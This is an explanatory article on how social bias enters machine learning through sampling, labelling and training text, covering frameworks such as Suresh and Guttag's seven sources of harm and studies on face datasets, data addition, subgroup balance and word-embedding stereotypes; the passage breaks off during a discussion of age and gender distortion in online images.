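# How Social Bias Enters Machine Learning Through Data, Labels and Language

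## What upstream bias is and how data becomes a model

Upstream bias is social bias that enters a machine learning system before or while people make its training data. Social bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats or depicts social groups, when people judge that difference unfair. For example, a recruiting tool might mark women down for being women. In machine learning, a program called a model picks up patterns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. People gather those examples, discard some, attach answers to them and sort them into categories, and this work is called upstream. Adapting, testing and using the model afterwards is called downstream.

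A model cannot get rid of upstream bias by learning its training data better, because even a model that learned the data perfectly would also learn whatever is wrong with them.

### From the world to a model

Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, illustrate the usual steps with an imaginary lender that wants software to decide loan applications. The lender's team first picks a target population, the people the data should represent. That could be everyone in the state, everyone with a credit card, or everyone who has applied for a loan before. Recording a whole population is rarely feasible, so the team takes a sample, perhaps from public records or a survey. For each person in the sample, it records features, the facts the model will use, such as income, occupation and debt history. It also records a label, the answer the model should learn to give.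 The label might be whether the person received a loan in the past, which records a loan officer's decision, or whether they paid one back, which records what the borrower did.

The team then makes smaller choices. It estimates missing credit histories and merges detailed occupations into broad ones like "physician". It also splits the data. Out of 1,000 people, 600 might go into training, 100 into a validation set for comparing versions of the model, and 300 into a test set that the team doesn't use until the end. During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the training labels as closely as it can get them. The finished model produces a score between 0 and 1, and the team chooses a cut-off that turns the score into "approve" or "deny". The people who apply may be quite different from the people in the sample. The test set also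 came from the same 1,000 people and has the same kind of label, so it shares any flaw in the sample or the label, and the test score won't reveal that flaw.

The large models behind chatbots go through a longer version of this process. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review, describes the stages. Developers collect text and images from across the internet, remove duplicates, filter out harmful material and try to cover a range of topics and sources. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model then processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. A language model mostly doesn't need hand-made labels at this stage, because it learns to predict the next piece of text and the text supplies the answer. The result is a base model, which has broad information but little ability to act as an assistant.

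Post-training shapes how the model responds. Developers train it further on chosen examples, reward answers that people prefer and, for maths or code, reward correct answers. Then they release it in a product with a chat window, web access and filters.

So people make upstream choices for such a model at two stages. Data curators choose its pretraining data, and later other people supply a new kind of label by writing example answers or comparing two replies. The earlier choices may matter more. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested over 780 saved versions of models from different points in training and found that social bias appears early in pretraining and stays largely stable through post-training.

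### Two meanings of bias and two kinds of harm

In statistics, bias is a systematic gap between an estimate and the true value, whether or not any injustice is involved. Random error makes some estimates too high and others too low, so it averages out, whereas bias shifts them all in the same direction. Suppose researchers estimate how severe an infection usually is, but have records only for patients whose doctors thought them ill enough to screen. The estimate will be too high because the mild cases are missing, and adding more records of the same kind will not correct it.

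Social bias can occur without statistical bias. If nine in ten nurses drawn by an image generator are women, that roughly matches the profession in many countries, so the generator has almost no statistical bias compared with the actual workforce. Someone may still judge the pictures unfair, on the grounds that boys and girls learn from them who belongs in the job. Measurement can establish that a difference exists and how large it is, but people rely on values to decide whether it is unfair.

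In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, written for the US standards agency NIST, Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) said that the statistical sense of bias is too narrow to cover the risks. They added two categories, systemic bias and human bias. Systemic bias comes from the ordinary rules and practices of institutions and requires no prejudice on anyone's part. Human bias consists of systematic errors in how people think. Elsafoury and Abercrombie (2023) reported in *On the Origins of Bias in NLP* that the statistical definition still dominated research on language technology. As a result, two papers can both report "bias" but have measured different things.

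The harms also fall into two kinds, a distinction that Solon Barocas and three colleagues drew in 2017 and that Suresh and Guttag adopt. Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds resources or opportunities from a group. For example, Amazon's CV-screening model favoured men over women with the same skills and qualifications, according to a 2018 Reuters report that Elsafoury and Abercrombie cite. Representational harm occurs when a system stereotypes a group, demeans it or leaves it out, whether or not anyone loses a job or a loan as a result. A language model that repeats a slur about a religious minority causes this kind of harm.

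One system can cause both kinds of harm. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) gives the example of language software that reinforces stereotypes about who has technical expertise and also mistakes women computer scientists for teachers, which removes them from a university's hiring pipeline. Lost jobs are fairly easy to count, but representational harm is harder to define, and *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) criticizes researchers for commonly leaving its definition vague. Representational harm can also start at several points as a model is built. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists stereotypes in the pretraining text, quality filters that favour what outsiders write about a group over what its members write, and post-training data that reduce the group to a single type.

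### The quarrel over "the data is biased"

In June 2020 a Twitter user gave a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama to a new image tool, which returned a sharp picture of a white man. The tool's method, described in *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020), searches the faces that an existing image generator can produce for one that matches the blurry original when shrunk. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, collected the argument that followed. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". LeCun said that the generator had learned mainly from pictures of white people, and that with a dataset from Senegal everyone would look African. Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher on fairness in AI, replied: "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." LeCun denied claiming this and listed five causes of societal bias: the data, the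 features, the model's architecture, its objective and the way people deploy it. But LeCun maintained that data is the main cause in modern systems, which learn their own features.

A later experiment on the same tool partly supports each side. Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, used pictures of cats and dogs instead of faces. With a dataset of 80% dogs and 20% cats, PULSE turned 80% of the cats into dogs and only 2% of the dogs into cats. With the proportions reversed, it got 1% of cats and 98% of dogs wrong. The make-up of the data determined which animal PULSE got wrong more often, as LeCun would expect. But the algorithm greatly amplified the imbalance in the data. If people uploaded 80% dogs and 20% cats, fewer than 6% of the resulting pictures would show cats.

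Suppose a cat is twice as likely as a dog to produce a particular blurry picture, but dogs are four times as common. The picture is then twice as likely to show a dog, so a program that always returns the most likely answer will return a dog every time. Jalal and colleagues recommend drawing the answer at random in proportion to its probability, which would return a cat in a third of such cases.

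Suresh and Guttag bring up LeCun's remark at the start of their paper. They object that it treats data as a finished object, separate from the many human decisions that produced it, and so doesn't show which decision to change, though they don't call it false. An early version of their framework dates from 2019, before the dispute over the remark, but the dispute showed why people wanted a more precise vocabulary.

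### Seven sources of harm

The framework sorts problems by the step where they arise. Three of its seven sources of problems are upstream, and the imaginary lender can illustrate each one.

Historical bias is bias that remains even when the data accurately record an unequal world. If women in a state earn less than men, an accurate table of incomes shows that gap, and a model that relies on income will reject more women.

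Representation bias arises when the data contain too few members of some group and the model works worse for them. If the lender sampled only credit-card holders, it would learn little about people who have never held a card. Even perfect sampling doesn't prevent this bias if the group is small. Suresh and Guttag mention a medical dataset of adults aged 18 to 40 in which perhaps 5% are pregnant, so a model has less data about pregnant people than about the others.

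Measurement bias arises when a feature or label measures the intended thing badly, or differently for different groups. Most labels are proxies, meaning recorded quantities that stand in for something nobody observes directly. A credit score, for example, stands in for creditworthiness. If a lender uses "received a loan" as its label, the model learns to imitate past loan officers, including any who were harder on some applicants than on others.

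The other four arise later: aggregation bias (using one model for groups that need different ones), learning bias (making a training choice that widens gaps in performance), evaluation bias (testing on data that do not represent the people who will use the system) and deployment bias (using a model for a purpose it was not intended for).

Suresh and Guttag acknowledge that the boundaries are not clean. Evaluation bias counts as downstream, but whoever collects the test data can repeat every upstream mistake. The makers of PULSE acknowledged this in documentation they added after the Obama picture. They had tested PULSE on a standard set of celebrity faces, almost 90% of them white, and they warned that bias in their field could go unnoticed as a result. Despite this overlap, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still uses the scheme's seven sources and adds two of its own.

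### Heart attacks and résumés

Suresh and Guttag use two invented cases to show why these distinctions are useful. In the first, a medical researcher trains a model on hospital records to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women than in men. She suspects that the records include too few women having heart attacks, so she adds more and retrains the model, and its performance on women improves. In the second, her co-worker trains a model on résumés to help hire lab technicians, using ratings from human assessors as the labels. The model is much less likely to pass women than men. He also adds many more examples of women, but the results don't change.

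The two cases differ in their labels. The hospital's records show whether a patient had a heart attack, and the model's only problem was a lack of examples. The résumé ratings were biased against women, so every added résumé came with the same bias.

Suresh and Guttag also put this in symbols. Let *X* and *Y* be the things one would like to know, such as a candidate's real experience and real ability. A sampling function *s* determines who gets into the dataset. Two measurement functions, *r* and *t*, turn *X* and *Y* into the recorded features *X′* and the recorded labels *Y′*. The model learns to predict *Y′* from *X′*, although the goal was to predict *Y* from *X*. Collecting data on more women changes only *s*, which fixes the heart-attack detector because its problem was in *s*. The résumé screener's problem is in *t*, so adding more résumés rated the same way won't fix it. It needs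 a better way of rating people. Historical bias is in *X* and *Y* themselves, across the whole population, so more data of the same kind won't remove it either, though deliberately over- or under-sampling some cases might.

The remedy therefore depends on the source. The two stories and their outcomes are made up, so this lesson needs a test. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested it on seven real datasets in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*. They altered the training data in a controlled way, either removing members of the disadvantaged group or flipping some of that group's positive labels to negative, and then tested the models on unaltered data. Their main measure was the gap between groups in the true positive rate, the share of real positives that a model correctly identifies.

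The results supported the lesson of the résumé example, that biased labels can produce a biased model. In a set of chest X-rays, the performance gap between men and women was initially 0.01. Flipping a fifth of the women's positive labels raised it to 0.09, and flipping all of them raised it to 0.48. There was weaker support for the lesson of the heart-attack example, that a model can fail women because its data includes too few of them. Removing every woman from the X-ray training data raised the gap only to 0.06, and on most of the datasets, removing the whole group hardly widened it. More data on women helps a model that has too few examples of them, but a performance gap does not prove that a model has too few.

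Ceccon and colleagues warn that adding a group with slightly biased labels can be worse for its members than leaving them out. Members did worse when included in six of eight comparisons, but the difference was larger than its standard deviation in only one of those six, so this is a reason for caution more than an established effect.

Worse, the man with the résumés may see his program become fairer by his own labels while it actually becomes less fair. In *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) took US census records labelled by whether a person earned over $50,000, and treated income as a flawed proxy for what someone's skills deserve. They simulated a second label to serve as the "true" answer, under which women qualified as often as men. Then they had a program collect more training examples, chosen to narrow the gap between the sexes. As the data grew,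 the gap in accuracy shrank when measured against the recorded labels but widened when measured against the simulated true ones. They found the same pattern with tweets in African American English, using labels from the annotators most biased against that dialect. Because the true labels were assumed, the simulation can't establish how often this happens in practice, but it does show that a fairness check can fail when it relies on the labels that caused the problem. Li and colleagues conclude that nobody can detect label bias from a dataset alone, because someone has to decide what the label should have measured and compare the recorded labels with that.

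## Who is in the data, and whether adding people helps

Even with perfect labels, representation bias can make a model fail people who are barely in its data. Suresh and Guttag describe three ways this bias comes about. A team can pick the wrong target population. Records that represent Boston well may not represent Indianapolis, and records from Boston thirty years ago may not represent Boston now. A team can also pick the right population, but some group within it may be small, like the pregnant patients mentioned earlier. Or it can sample unevenly, so that some people are more likely than others to be in the data.

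Samples are often uneven because the people collecting the data used whoever was nearby. TIMIT, a set of speech recordings made under a 1986 US military research programme, has 630 speakers, most of them employees of the electronics company Texas Instruments. According to the textbook chapter *Datasets*, 578 of the speakers were White and 26 were Black, and 70% were men. The makers also recorded a few people with foreign accents but left those recordings off the published disc.

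ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that shaped a decade of computer vision research, has a similar history on a larger scale. Its makers took nouns from a database of English words, searched for each one on search engines and the photo site Flickr, and paid online workers to check that each picture matched its noun. The roughly 49,000 workers lived in 167 countries, but Suresh and Guttag report that about 45% of the images in the widely used version came from the United States and most of the rest from elsewhere in North America or from Western Europe. Only 1% came from China and 2.1% from India, although about a third of the world's people live in those two countries.

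In 2017, Shankar and colleagues found that a classifier trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on some categories of images from under-sampled countries. For example, it was worse at recognizing bridegrooms from Pakistan and India, presumably because most grooms in its training images wore dark suits rather than turbans and garlands.

### Face and image systems since Gender Shades

In the best-known case, *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph and found that they performed significantly worse on dark-skinned women. Good average scores had hidden this. Companies responded by collecting more data on the groups their programs had failed. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues recount in *Representation Matters* (2021) that this reduced errors for those groups and often also raised overall accuracy. This remains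 some of the best practical evidence that adding people can work.

Gaps in how well models work for different groups were still easy to find in 2025. Researchers at Sony AI built a test set called FHIBE, with 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025), Xiang, Andrews and colleagues used it to test common models on eight tasks, such as finding a face in a picture or deciding whether two pictures show the same person. The models more often did best on people aged 18 to 29, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry, and worst on people over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry.

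Some models departed from this pattern, though. The face detector RetinaFace did worst on fair-skinned people of African ancestry who use he/him pronouns. Another detector, MTCNN, did best on people with the same skin type and ancestry who use she/her. The face-matching programs FaceNet and ArcFace and the image-and-text models CLIP and BLIP-2 all date from before 2025, so the results describe software in common use rather than the best available.

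The FHIBE team also looked for the causes of bias and often found something other than a shortage of training examples. For example, three face-matching programs were less accurate for people who use she/her, and the team traced the difference to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. A developer could therefore make the program less sensitive to hair instead of collecting more women's faces.

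In another task, finding people in pictures, one model seemed to do better on people with darker skin in FHIBE and on people with lighter skin in FACET, an older test set. Differences in how much of the body was visible explained much of this. Among FHIBE pictures that showed most of the body, the difference by skin tone was no longer statistically significant.

### The learning curve of a group

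There are still good reasons to expect worse predictions for small groups. First, when a group has few examples, what a model learns about it depends heavily on which people happened to be included. Second, training usually minimises the average error over everyone. Suppose the data contain 10,000 people from a large group and 400 from a small one. If a change corrects 100 errors in the large group but causes 80 new ones in the small group, it lowers the average error, so training will favour it even though the small group's error rate rises by 20 percentage points.

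In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) describe how a group's error falls as its examples accumulate:

*error = floor + c × n⁻ᵃ*

Here *n* is the number of training examples from the group. The constant *c* sets how much error comes from having little data, and *a* sets how fast that error shrinks as *n* grows. The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited examples.

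If the floor is 0.05, *c* = 1 and *a* = 0.5, the last term is 1 divided by the square root of *n*. The group with 10,000 examples then has an error of 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06, and the group with 400 has an error of 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. If the team adds 1,200 people from the small group, bringing it to 1,600, its error falls to 0.075. Adding 1,200 people to the large group instead would lower its error by only about a twentieth of a percentage point. Returns diminish for the small group too, because halving the part of the error above the floor takes four times as many people.

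Rolf and colleagues used a similar curve to calculate how to divide a fixed number of training examples between groups. If the groups differ only in size, error over the whole population is lowest when each group's share of the data is proportional to its population share raised to the power 1/(*a* + 1). With *a* = 0.5, a group that makes up 10% of the population should get about 19% of the training data. So even a developer who cares only about average error should over-represent small groups.

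Real data follow the formula only roughly. In a trial with book reviews, Rolf and colleagues fitted the curves to a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each of two genres, then calculated which split would minimize the higher of the two genres' errors. Across ten repetitions, the recommended share of one genre in a new dataset eight times the size of the pilot ranged from almost nothing to 82%. A small pilot can therefore suggest which way to shift the split, but it can't reliably give a precise target.

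### When the floor is higher for one group

Now suppose the small group's floor is 0.08 instead of 0.05. With 10,000 examples from each group, the error is 0.09 for the small group and 0.06 for the other. With unlimited examples, the errors are 0.08 and 0.05. More data lowers both errors, but the gap stays at three percentage points.

A group's error floor can be higher because the recorded facts predict its outcomes less well, which Chen and colleagues call noise, or because the type of model is too simple to fit that group. A more flexible model may fix the second problem, but the first requires new facts about each person. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, equalising the errors means either measuring something more or accepting a model worse than the best possible one.

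They tried this on US census records, predicting who earned over $50,000. Their model missed high earners more often among women than among men. Raising the training set from 1,000 records to 10,000 cut that gap by 40%, but they estimated from the fitted curves that about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited records. For the opposite mistake, wrongly predicting a high income, they estimated that a gap of about 8 points would remain, roughly the same as with the data they had.

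Executives and managers stood out because the model missed 41% of the high-earning women in that group but only 16% of the high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded facts may explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, splitting "manager" into finer categories might help more than adding women to the data.

Smaller groups don't always get worse predictions. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths from the notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients, the error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the data, compared with 71% for white patients. A standard model trained on the census records is about 85% accurate overall and nearly 93% accurate on women, as *Datasets* points out, because almost every woman in the 1994 data earned less than the cut-off and "no" is nearly always the right answer. The model tends to miss the women who did earn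 more, yet a team that looked only at accuracy would conclude that it needed to improve the predictions for men.

### When added data do harm

The learning curve applies when new examples resemble the old ones. A hospital that has used all its own records usually can't get more of the same, so it adds records from other hospitals, whose patients, equipment and record-keeping differ. These differences hurt the model even as the larger sample helps it. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) call this *The Data Addition Dilemma*.

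In one study, researchers used records from 12 American hospitals to train models that predict which intensive-care patients will die. The main score, AUC, is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding records from one hospital to the training data raised the score by 0.08 at a second hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at a third. At another hospital, a model trained only on that hospital's records scored 0.842. Adding records from the three most similar hospitals raised the score to 0.855, while adding records from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826.

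The share of Black patients ranged from 1% to 53% across the hospitals, but differences in race, age and sex did not significantly predict how much worse a model from one hospital would perform at another. A better predictor was how easily a second program could tell the two hospitals' records apart.

Adding data had an inconsistent effect on the worst-served group. At one hospital, adding the three most similar sources raised that group's accuracy from 0.58 to 0.83. At the hospital where the same approach had raised the overall score to 0.855, it lowered the worst-served group's accuracy from 0.75 to 0.50. Shen and colleagues attribute this to small samples. With 400 test patients per hospital, a few patients can change a group's accuracy a lot.

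In a follow-up focused on groups, *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) started with 1,000 patients from one hospital and added up to 1,000 from another. At one hospital, every addition improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but accuracy nearly always fell for patients recorded as "Other". They then tested three obvious rules for choosing data to help a group. They tried picking a source that raised the group's share of the training set, the source with the most members of the group, and the source whose members of the group most resembled the hospital's own. None of these rules reliably helped the group.

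A group's accuracy did track the gap between the model's predicted rate of the outcome and the group's true rate. This is partly arithmetic. If a model predicts that 5% of a group will die and 12% do, at least 7% of its predictions for that group must be wrong. Still, a team can check for this gap, and Tan and colleagues got the best results by adding data and then correcting the model's scores.

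Extra data can also make models worse in settings other than intensive care. Rolf and colleagues had 16,965 photographs of skin lesions from several studies. Over two-fifths of them (7,401) came from a single study in which every lesion was benign. Leaving that study out of training raised the AUC on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905.

### When balance matters

Some of the conflicting results make sense if a model can learn about one group from another group's data. Rolf and colleagues allow for this by adding a term to their curve for the total number of examples from all groups. Where the signs of a disease look the same in men and women, a model can learn about women from images of men. This may be why the gap widened so little when Ceccon and colleagues removed every woman from a set of chest X-rays.

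In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) studied when a group's share of the training data affects how well a model performs on that group. They gave already trained models a further round of training, keeping the amount of data fixed and varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether they made up all or none of the data in this round. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on pictures from one source when the round included none of them. The usual explanations didn't predict which groups would benefit from a larger share. Some groups gained nothing even though they had been rare in the model's earlier training or the model had performed badly on them.

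The distance between the groups inside the model did predict it. A model turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that places it near pictures the model treats as similar. Alloula and colleagues illustrate the idea with red and green handwritten digits, which a model must sort into odd and even. Colour is irrelevant to the task, so the model places red and green sevens close together, and training on green ones is enough for it to classify both. But a model that has seen only the digits below five can't work out from their shapes that a seven is odd, so it needs sevens in its training data.

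They also proved a limit on how much changing the mix of groups can affect a group's accuracy when only the last stage of the model is retrained. Let *ε* be the largest difference between two groups in how likely their embeddings are to fall in any given region, among examples with the same correct answer. The group's accuracy can then change by at most 2*ε* plus the change in overall accuracy. If *ε* is 0.02 and overall accuracy stays the same, rebalancing can change the group's accuracy by at most 4 percentage points.

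In two large radiology models, balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing by the type of procedure or the angle of the X-ray raised accuracy by 2 or 3 points. A team with a limited budget would do better to collect more kinds of X-ray, at least for that task. But each of these models had already been trained on over a million images. When Alloula and colleagues trained smaller models from scratch, the mix of data mattered up to ten times as much. They also used crude demographic categories, such as white and non-white, and they warn that people could misuse the finding about gender and race to avoid spending money on data for marginalised groups.

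Balancing the data can affect stereotypes as well as accuracy. CLIP is a model that learns to match pictures with captions, and developers build it into many other systems. For *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained over 150 versions of it, each on a billion pairs of pictures and text. They trained some versions on the original data and others on data with about a tenth of the examples removed, so that men and women appeared equally often and gender was no longer correlated with occupation.

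Balancing the data reduced the model's tendency to favour "man" or "woman" for pictures that gave no evidence of either, and its tendency to tie occupations to one gender. Using balanced data for just the last tenth of training had a large effect on the first tendency. The second fell only gradually as the model trained longer on balanced data.

A model might still link pilots with men if cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. So the researchers also tried to remove the links between gender and a list of such intermediate items, including computers and briefcases. This helped with the first problem but made the second worse, probably because no selection of examples could satisfy so many conditions at once. Balancing the data also tended to improve the sorting of pictures into categories and to worsen searches that match pictures with text, although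 better-quality data and a newer model design seemed to prevent the decline in search performance. The researchers concluded that balanced data help but are not enough to make the systems built on CLIP behave fairly.

### Consent, pay and surveillance

Including more people in the data can make a system more accurate, and it also helps testers find out whom the system fails. If a group is missing from the test data, nobody learns from the results that the system works badly for that group. Its members may then face errors that no one has measured when they use the system to unlock a phone or have a scan read.

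The objections are mostly about how people get into the data and what happens afterwards. Makers of large image datasets have usually taken pictures from the web without asking. Xiang and colleagues compared FHIBE with 27 datasets of people that researchers had used in fairness tests. Only four mentioned consent, and the makers of seven well-known ones had withdrawn them, usually without saying why. The people pictured in such datasets are not paid, and the workers who label the pictures are often paid little. A company that fixes a gap by scraping more faces takes more from people it has already served worse.

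Rolf and colleagues warn that targeted data collection can place an undue burden of surveillance on the groups it is meant to help. Better accuracy can also be unwelcome, for example when police use face recognition to identify people at protests. Dark-skinned women risk being mistaken for someone else if the software works badly on them, but become easier to track if it works well. More data addresses only the first danger, so someone who thinks the police should not use the software at all has no reason to want it improved.

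FHIBE addresses the objections about consent and pay. Its makers told participants what the pictures were for and let them describe themselves instead of having strangers guess their traits. Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. The median participant earned 12 times the local minimum wage. Software painted out bystanders who had not agreed to appear, and a person then checked each picture. Africa accounts for 45% of the images, a far larger share than in most such datasets.

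The FHIBE team collected 28,703 pictures for nearly $308,500, or $10.75 each, and spent around $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. That comes to about $74 for each picture it released, not counting the pay of the 25 staff who worked on the project. Ten thousand pictures can be enough for a test set like FHIBE, but at $10.75 a picture, the billion pairs used to train one version of CLIP would cost over $10 billion. Dividing FHIBE by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone together gives 1,234 groups, half of which contain nine pictures or fewer. The consent of the people in a test set also does not cover the people whom a face-recognition system later scans.

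Community-led projects try to change who makes decisions about data. Masakhane, a grassroots network of African researchers, builds language datasets with speakers of African languages, who work as researchers and translators as well as supplying text. This gives a community more say over how its data are used than paying people for their photographs does. It also relies on people having the time and money to do the work.

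### What dataset curators say stands in the way

*A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), by Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues, is based on interviews with 30 people who had built datasets with fairness in mind. Time and money come up repeatedly among the challenges it describes. Sony funded the study, and some of the researchers also worked on FHIBE. Most of the curators were in North America and Europe, so the study provides less evidence about the difficulties elsewhere.

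Some obstacles were practical. One curator found plenty of pictures from India, Japan and the United States but struggled to find any from the Middle East and Africa. Another had trouble reaching people in very small regions, where a project might first have to hand out smartphones. A third offered medical experts $75 or $100 an hour to label X-rays and still couldn't recruit enough. Curators who hired outside firms often couldn't learn who had done the work or exactly what the workers had earned.

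Curators also faced legal obstacles. One prepared a clinical dataset, then found that French privacy law prevented its release. Another spent two years downloading material by hand because the source did not allow automatic collection. Some stored only links to pictures to avoid copyright trouble, but links break, which can leave a balanced dataset unbalanced.

Curators also saw little reward for the work. Research on models brought more recognition than research on data, and funders were reluctant to pay to maintain datasets. Several curators worried about scale, because careful collection tends to produce small datasets. One doubted that developers would train on a fair dataset unless it was very large. Some had settled for making test sets instead.

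A few questioned the goal of balancing data. One asked what happens when a model trained on balanced data is used in the real world, which "is imbalanced". The worry is justified when balancing changes how common an outcome appears to be, because the model may then predict the wrong rate for a group. Tan and colleagues found that this error matters most. But a training set doesn't have to mirror the population to work well for it. Rolf and colleagues calculated that copying the population's proportions can leave small groups with too little data, even when the only aim is the best average performance.

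## Accurate records of an unequal world

Better sampling and labels do not remove historical bias. The harm it causes is often representational. Suresh and Guttag give the example of language software that associates "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men.

Most nurses are women, so a model that links "nurse" with "she" has learned something true, and it isn't obvious why anyone should call that bias.

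### How researchers measure a link between words

Much of the early evidence came from embeddings of words instead of pictures. A word's embedding is a list of numbers, typically about 300, based on the words that appear around it in a large body of text. To compare two words, researchers treat each list as an arrow and take the cosine of the angle between the arrows. This cosine similarity is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

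Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, built a test on this measure. The journal *Science* published a later version in 2017. The test compares a word *w* with two sets of words, for example female words *A* ("she", "woman") and male words *B* ("he", "man"):

*score(w) = mean similarity of w to A − mean similarity of w to B*

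Suppose "nurse" has a similarity of 0.6 to "she" and 0.5 to "woman", but only 0.3 to "he" and 0.2 to "man". Its score is the female average minus the male average, 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30, so it leans female. If "engineer" averages 0.20 with the female words and 0.45 with the male ones, its score is −0.25, so it leans male.

A single word can mislead because it may have several meanings, so the full test compares two groups of words. If "librarian" scores 0.20 and "programmer" scores −0.15, then "nurse" and "librarian" average 0.25 and the other two words average −0.20, a gap of 0.45. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of all four scores, about 0.23, gives an effect size of about 1.95, out of a maximum of 2. To see whether chance could explain the gap, researchers reshuffle the words between the two groups and count how often a random split produces a gap at least as large.

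### Flowers, names and jobs

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues took their word lists from psychology, mostly from studies that used the Implicit Association Test. In that test, people sort words as fast as they can. Psychologists treat a faster response to a pairing, such as flowers with pleasant words, as a sign that the person links the two. The researchers tried the same lists on an existing embedding trained on about 840 billion words from the web.

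In the embedding, words for flowers were closer to pleasant words than words for insects were, with an effect size of 1.50. Names common among European Americans were closer to pleasant words than names common among African Americans were (1.41). Men's names were closer to career words, and women's names to family words (1.81). In an earlier field experiment, economists had answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name, and applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview offer. Most of those names were common enough to test in the embedding, and the European American names were again closer to pleasant words. These effect sizes measure distances between sets of words, so they are not comparable with effect sizes from tests on people.

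The same method also recovered facts. Across 50 occupations, a version of the gender score had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in each occupation who were women, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line match. For first names that both sexes use, the correlation with the percentage of people with each name who were women was 0.84. The embedding therefore contained both racial prejudice and labour statistics, with nothing in the numbers to distinguish them.

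In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) tracked links between words and gender over time, using a separate embedding for each decade of American text. On average, occupations were more closely associated with men, but this bias shrank from the 1950s to the 1990s as women's share of those jobs grew. In a more recent embedding trained on news articles, occupations with about as many women as men were not measurably closer to either gender. The ten adjectives most closely associated with women also changed. They included "placid" and "delicate" in 1910, and "maternal" and "caring" in 1990.

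### From a profession to a person

Someone could use these results to defend the models, arguing that text records the world as it is, so a model that has learned the text well makes the best available predictions about both individual people and whole professions. They could add that a true report does no harm in itself, so anyone who dislikes it should change the world rather than the model.

The step from professions to individual people is the easiest to test. Turkish has one pronoun, *o*, for both "he" and "she". In 2016, Google Translate rendered two Turkish sentences with *o* as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." When Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tried all 50 occupations, the program used "he" for most and "she" for about a quarter, perhaps partly because English writers have long used "he" as a default. The gender scores from the embedding predicted almost perfectly which pronoun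 the program would use.

If nine in ten nurses are women, a translator that always writes "she" for a nurse is right nine times in ten, and no other fixed choice does better. But it is wrong about every male nurse, and it turns a workforce that is 90% female into one that is 100% female, much as PULSE turned most cats into dogs when dogs were more common in the data. The guess is also unnecessary, because the Turkish sentence doesn't give the nurse's sex and a translation that offers both pronouns is more faithful to it.

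A group average becomes less useful as more facts about a person become available. If a woman with a degree and ten years of experience applies for an engineering job, the small share of women among engineers is no evidence of how good she is at the work.

But sometimes a guess about the group is what someone needs. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues give the example of a program that studies old job advertisements to infer whether men or women did the work. The link between "nurse" and "she" would help that program but would be harmful in one that decides which applicants would make good nurses.

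### When the record is wrong

The defence also depends on text recording the world accurately. The embedding had a correlation of 0.90 with the job statistics, but stereotypes usually follow those statistics too. Garg and colleagues tried to separate their effects. For each occupation, they had the actual share of women and a rating by online workers of how strongly people associate the job with women or men. On its own, the share of women explained 41% of the variation in the embedding's gender lean, and the stereotype rating explained 66%. When they analysed both together, the stereotype rating still predicted the lean, while the share of women added nothing detectable. The raters may not represent the American public, and it is hard to separate two measures that move together. Even so, the embedding seems to have reflected stereotypes about jobs more closely than the actual share of women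 in them.

Some psychologists argue that common stereotypes must be largely accurate to have spread so widely, while others think they are often exaggerated or illusory. The dispute is hard to settle for traits like intelligence, because people disagree about how to measure them. Age is easier because everyone has a birth date. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) therefore studied age in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, asking whether the internet shows women as younger than men and whether working women really are younger.

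The researchers used nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sites including Google, Wikipedia and YouTube. For one large set, they searched Google for thousands of social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", and paid people to judge the sex and age of each face. Women looked younger than men on every platform. Yet US census data showed no clear age difference between working women and men from 2009 onwards, and jobs with more women did not have younger workers.

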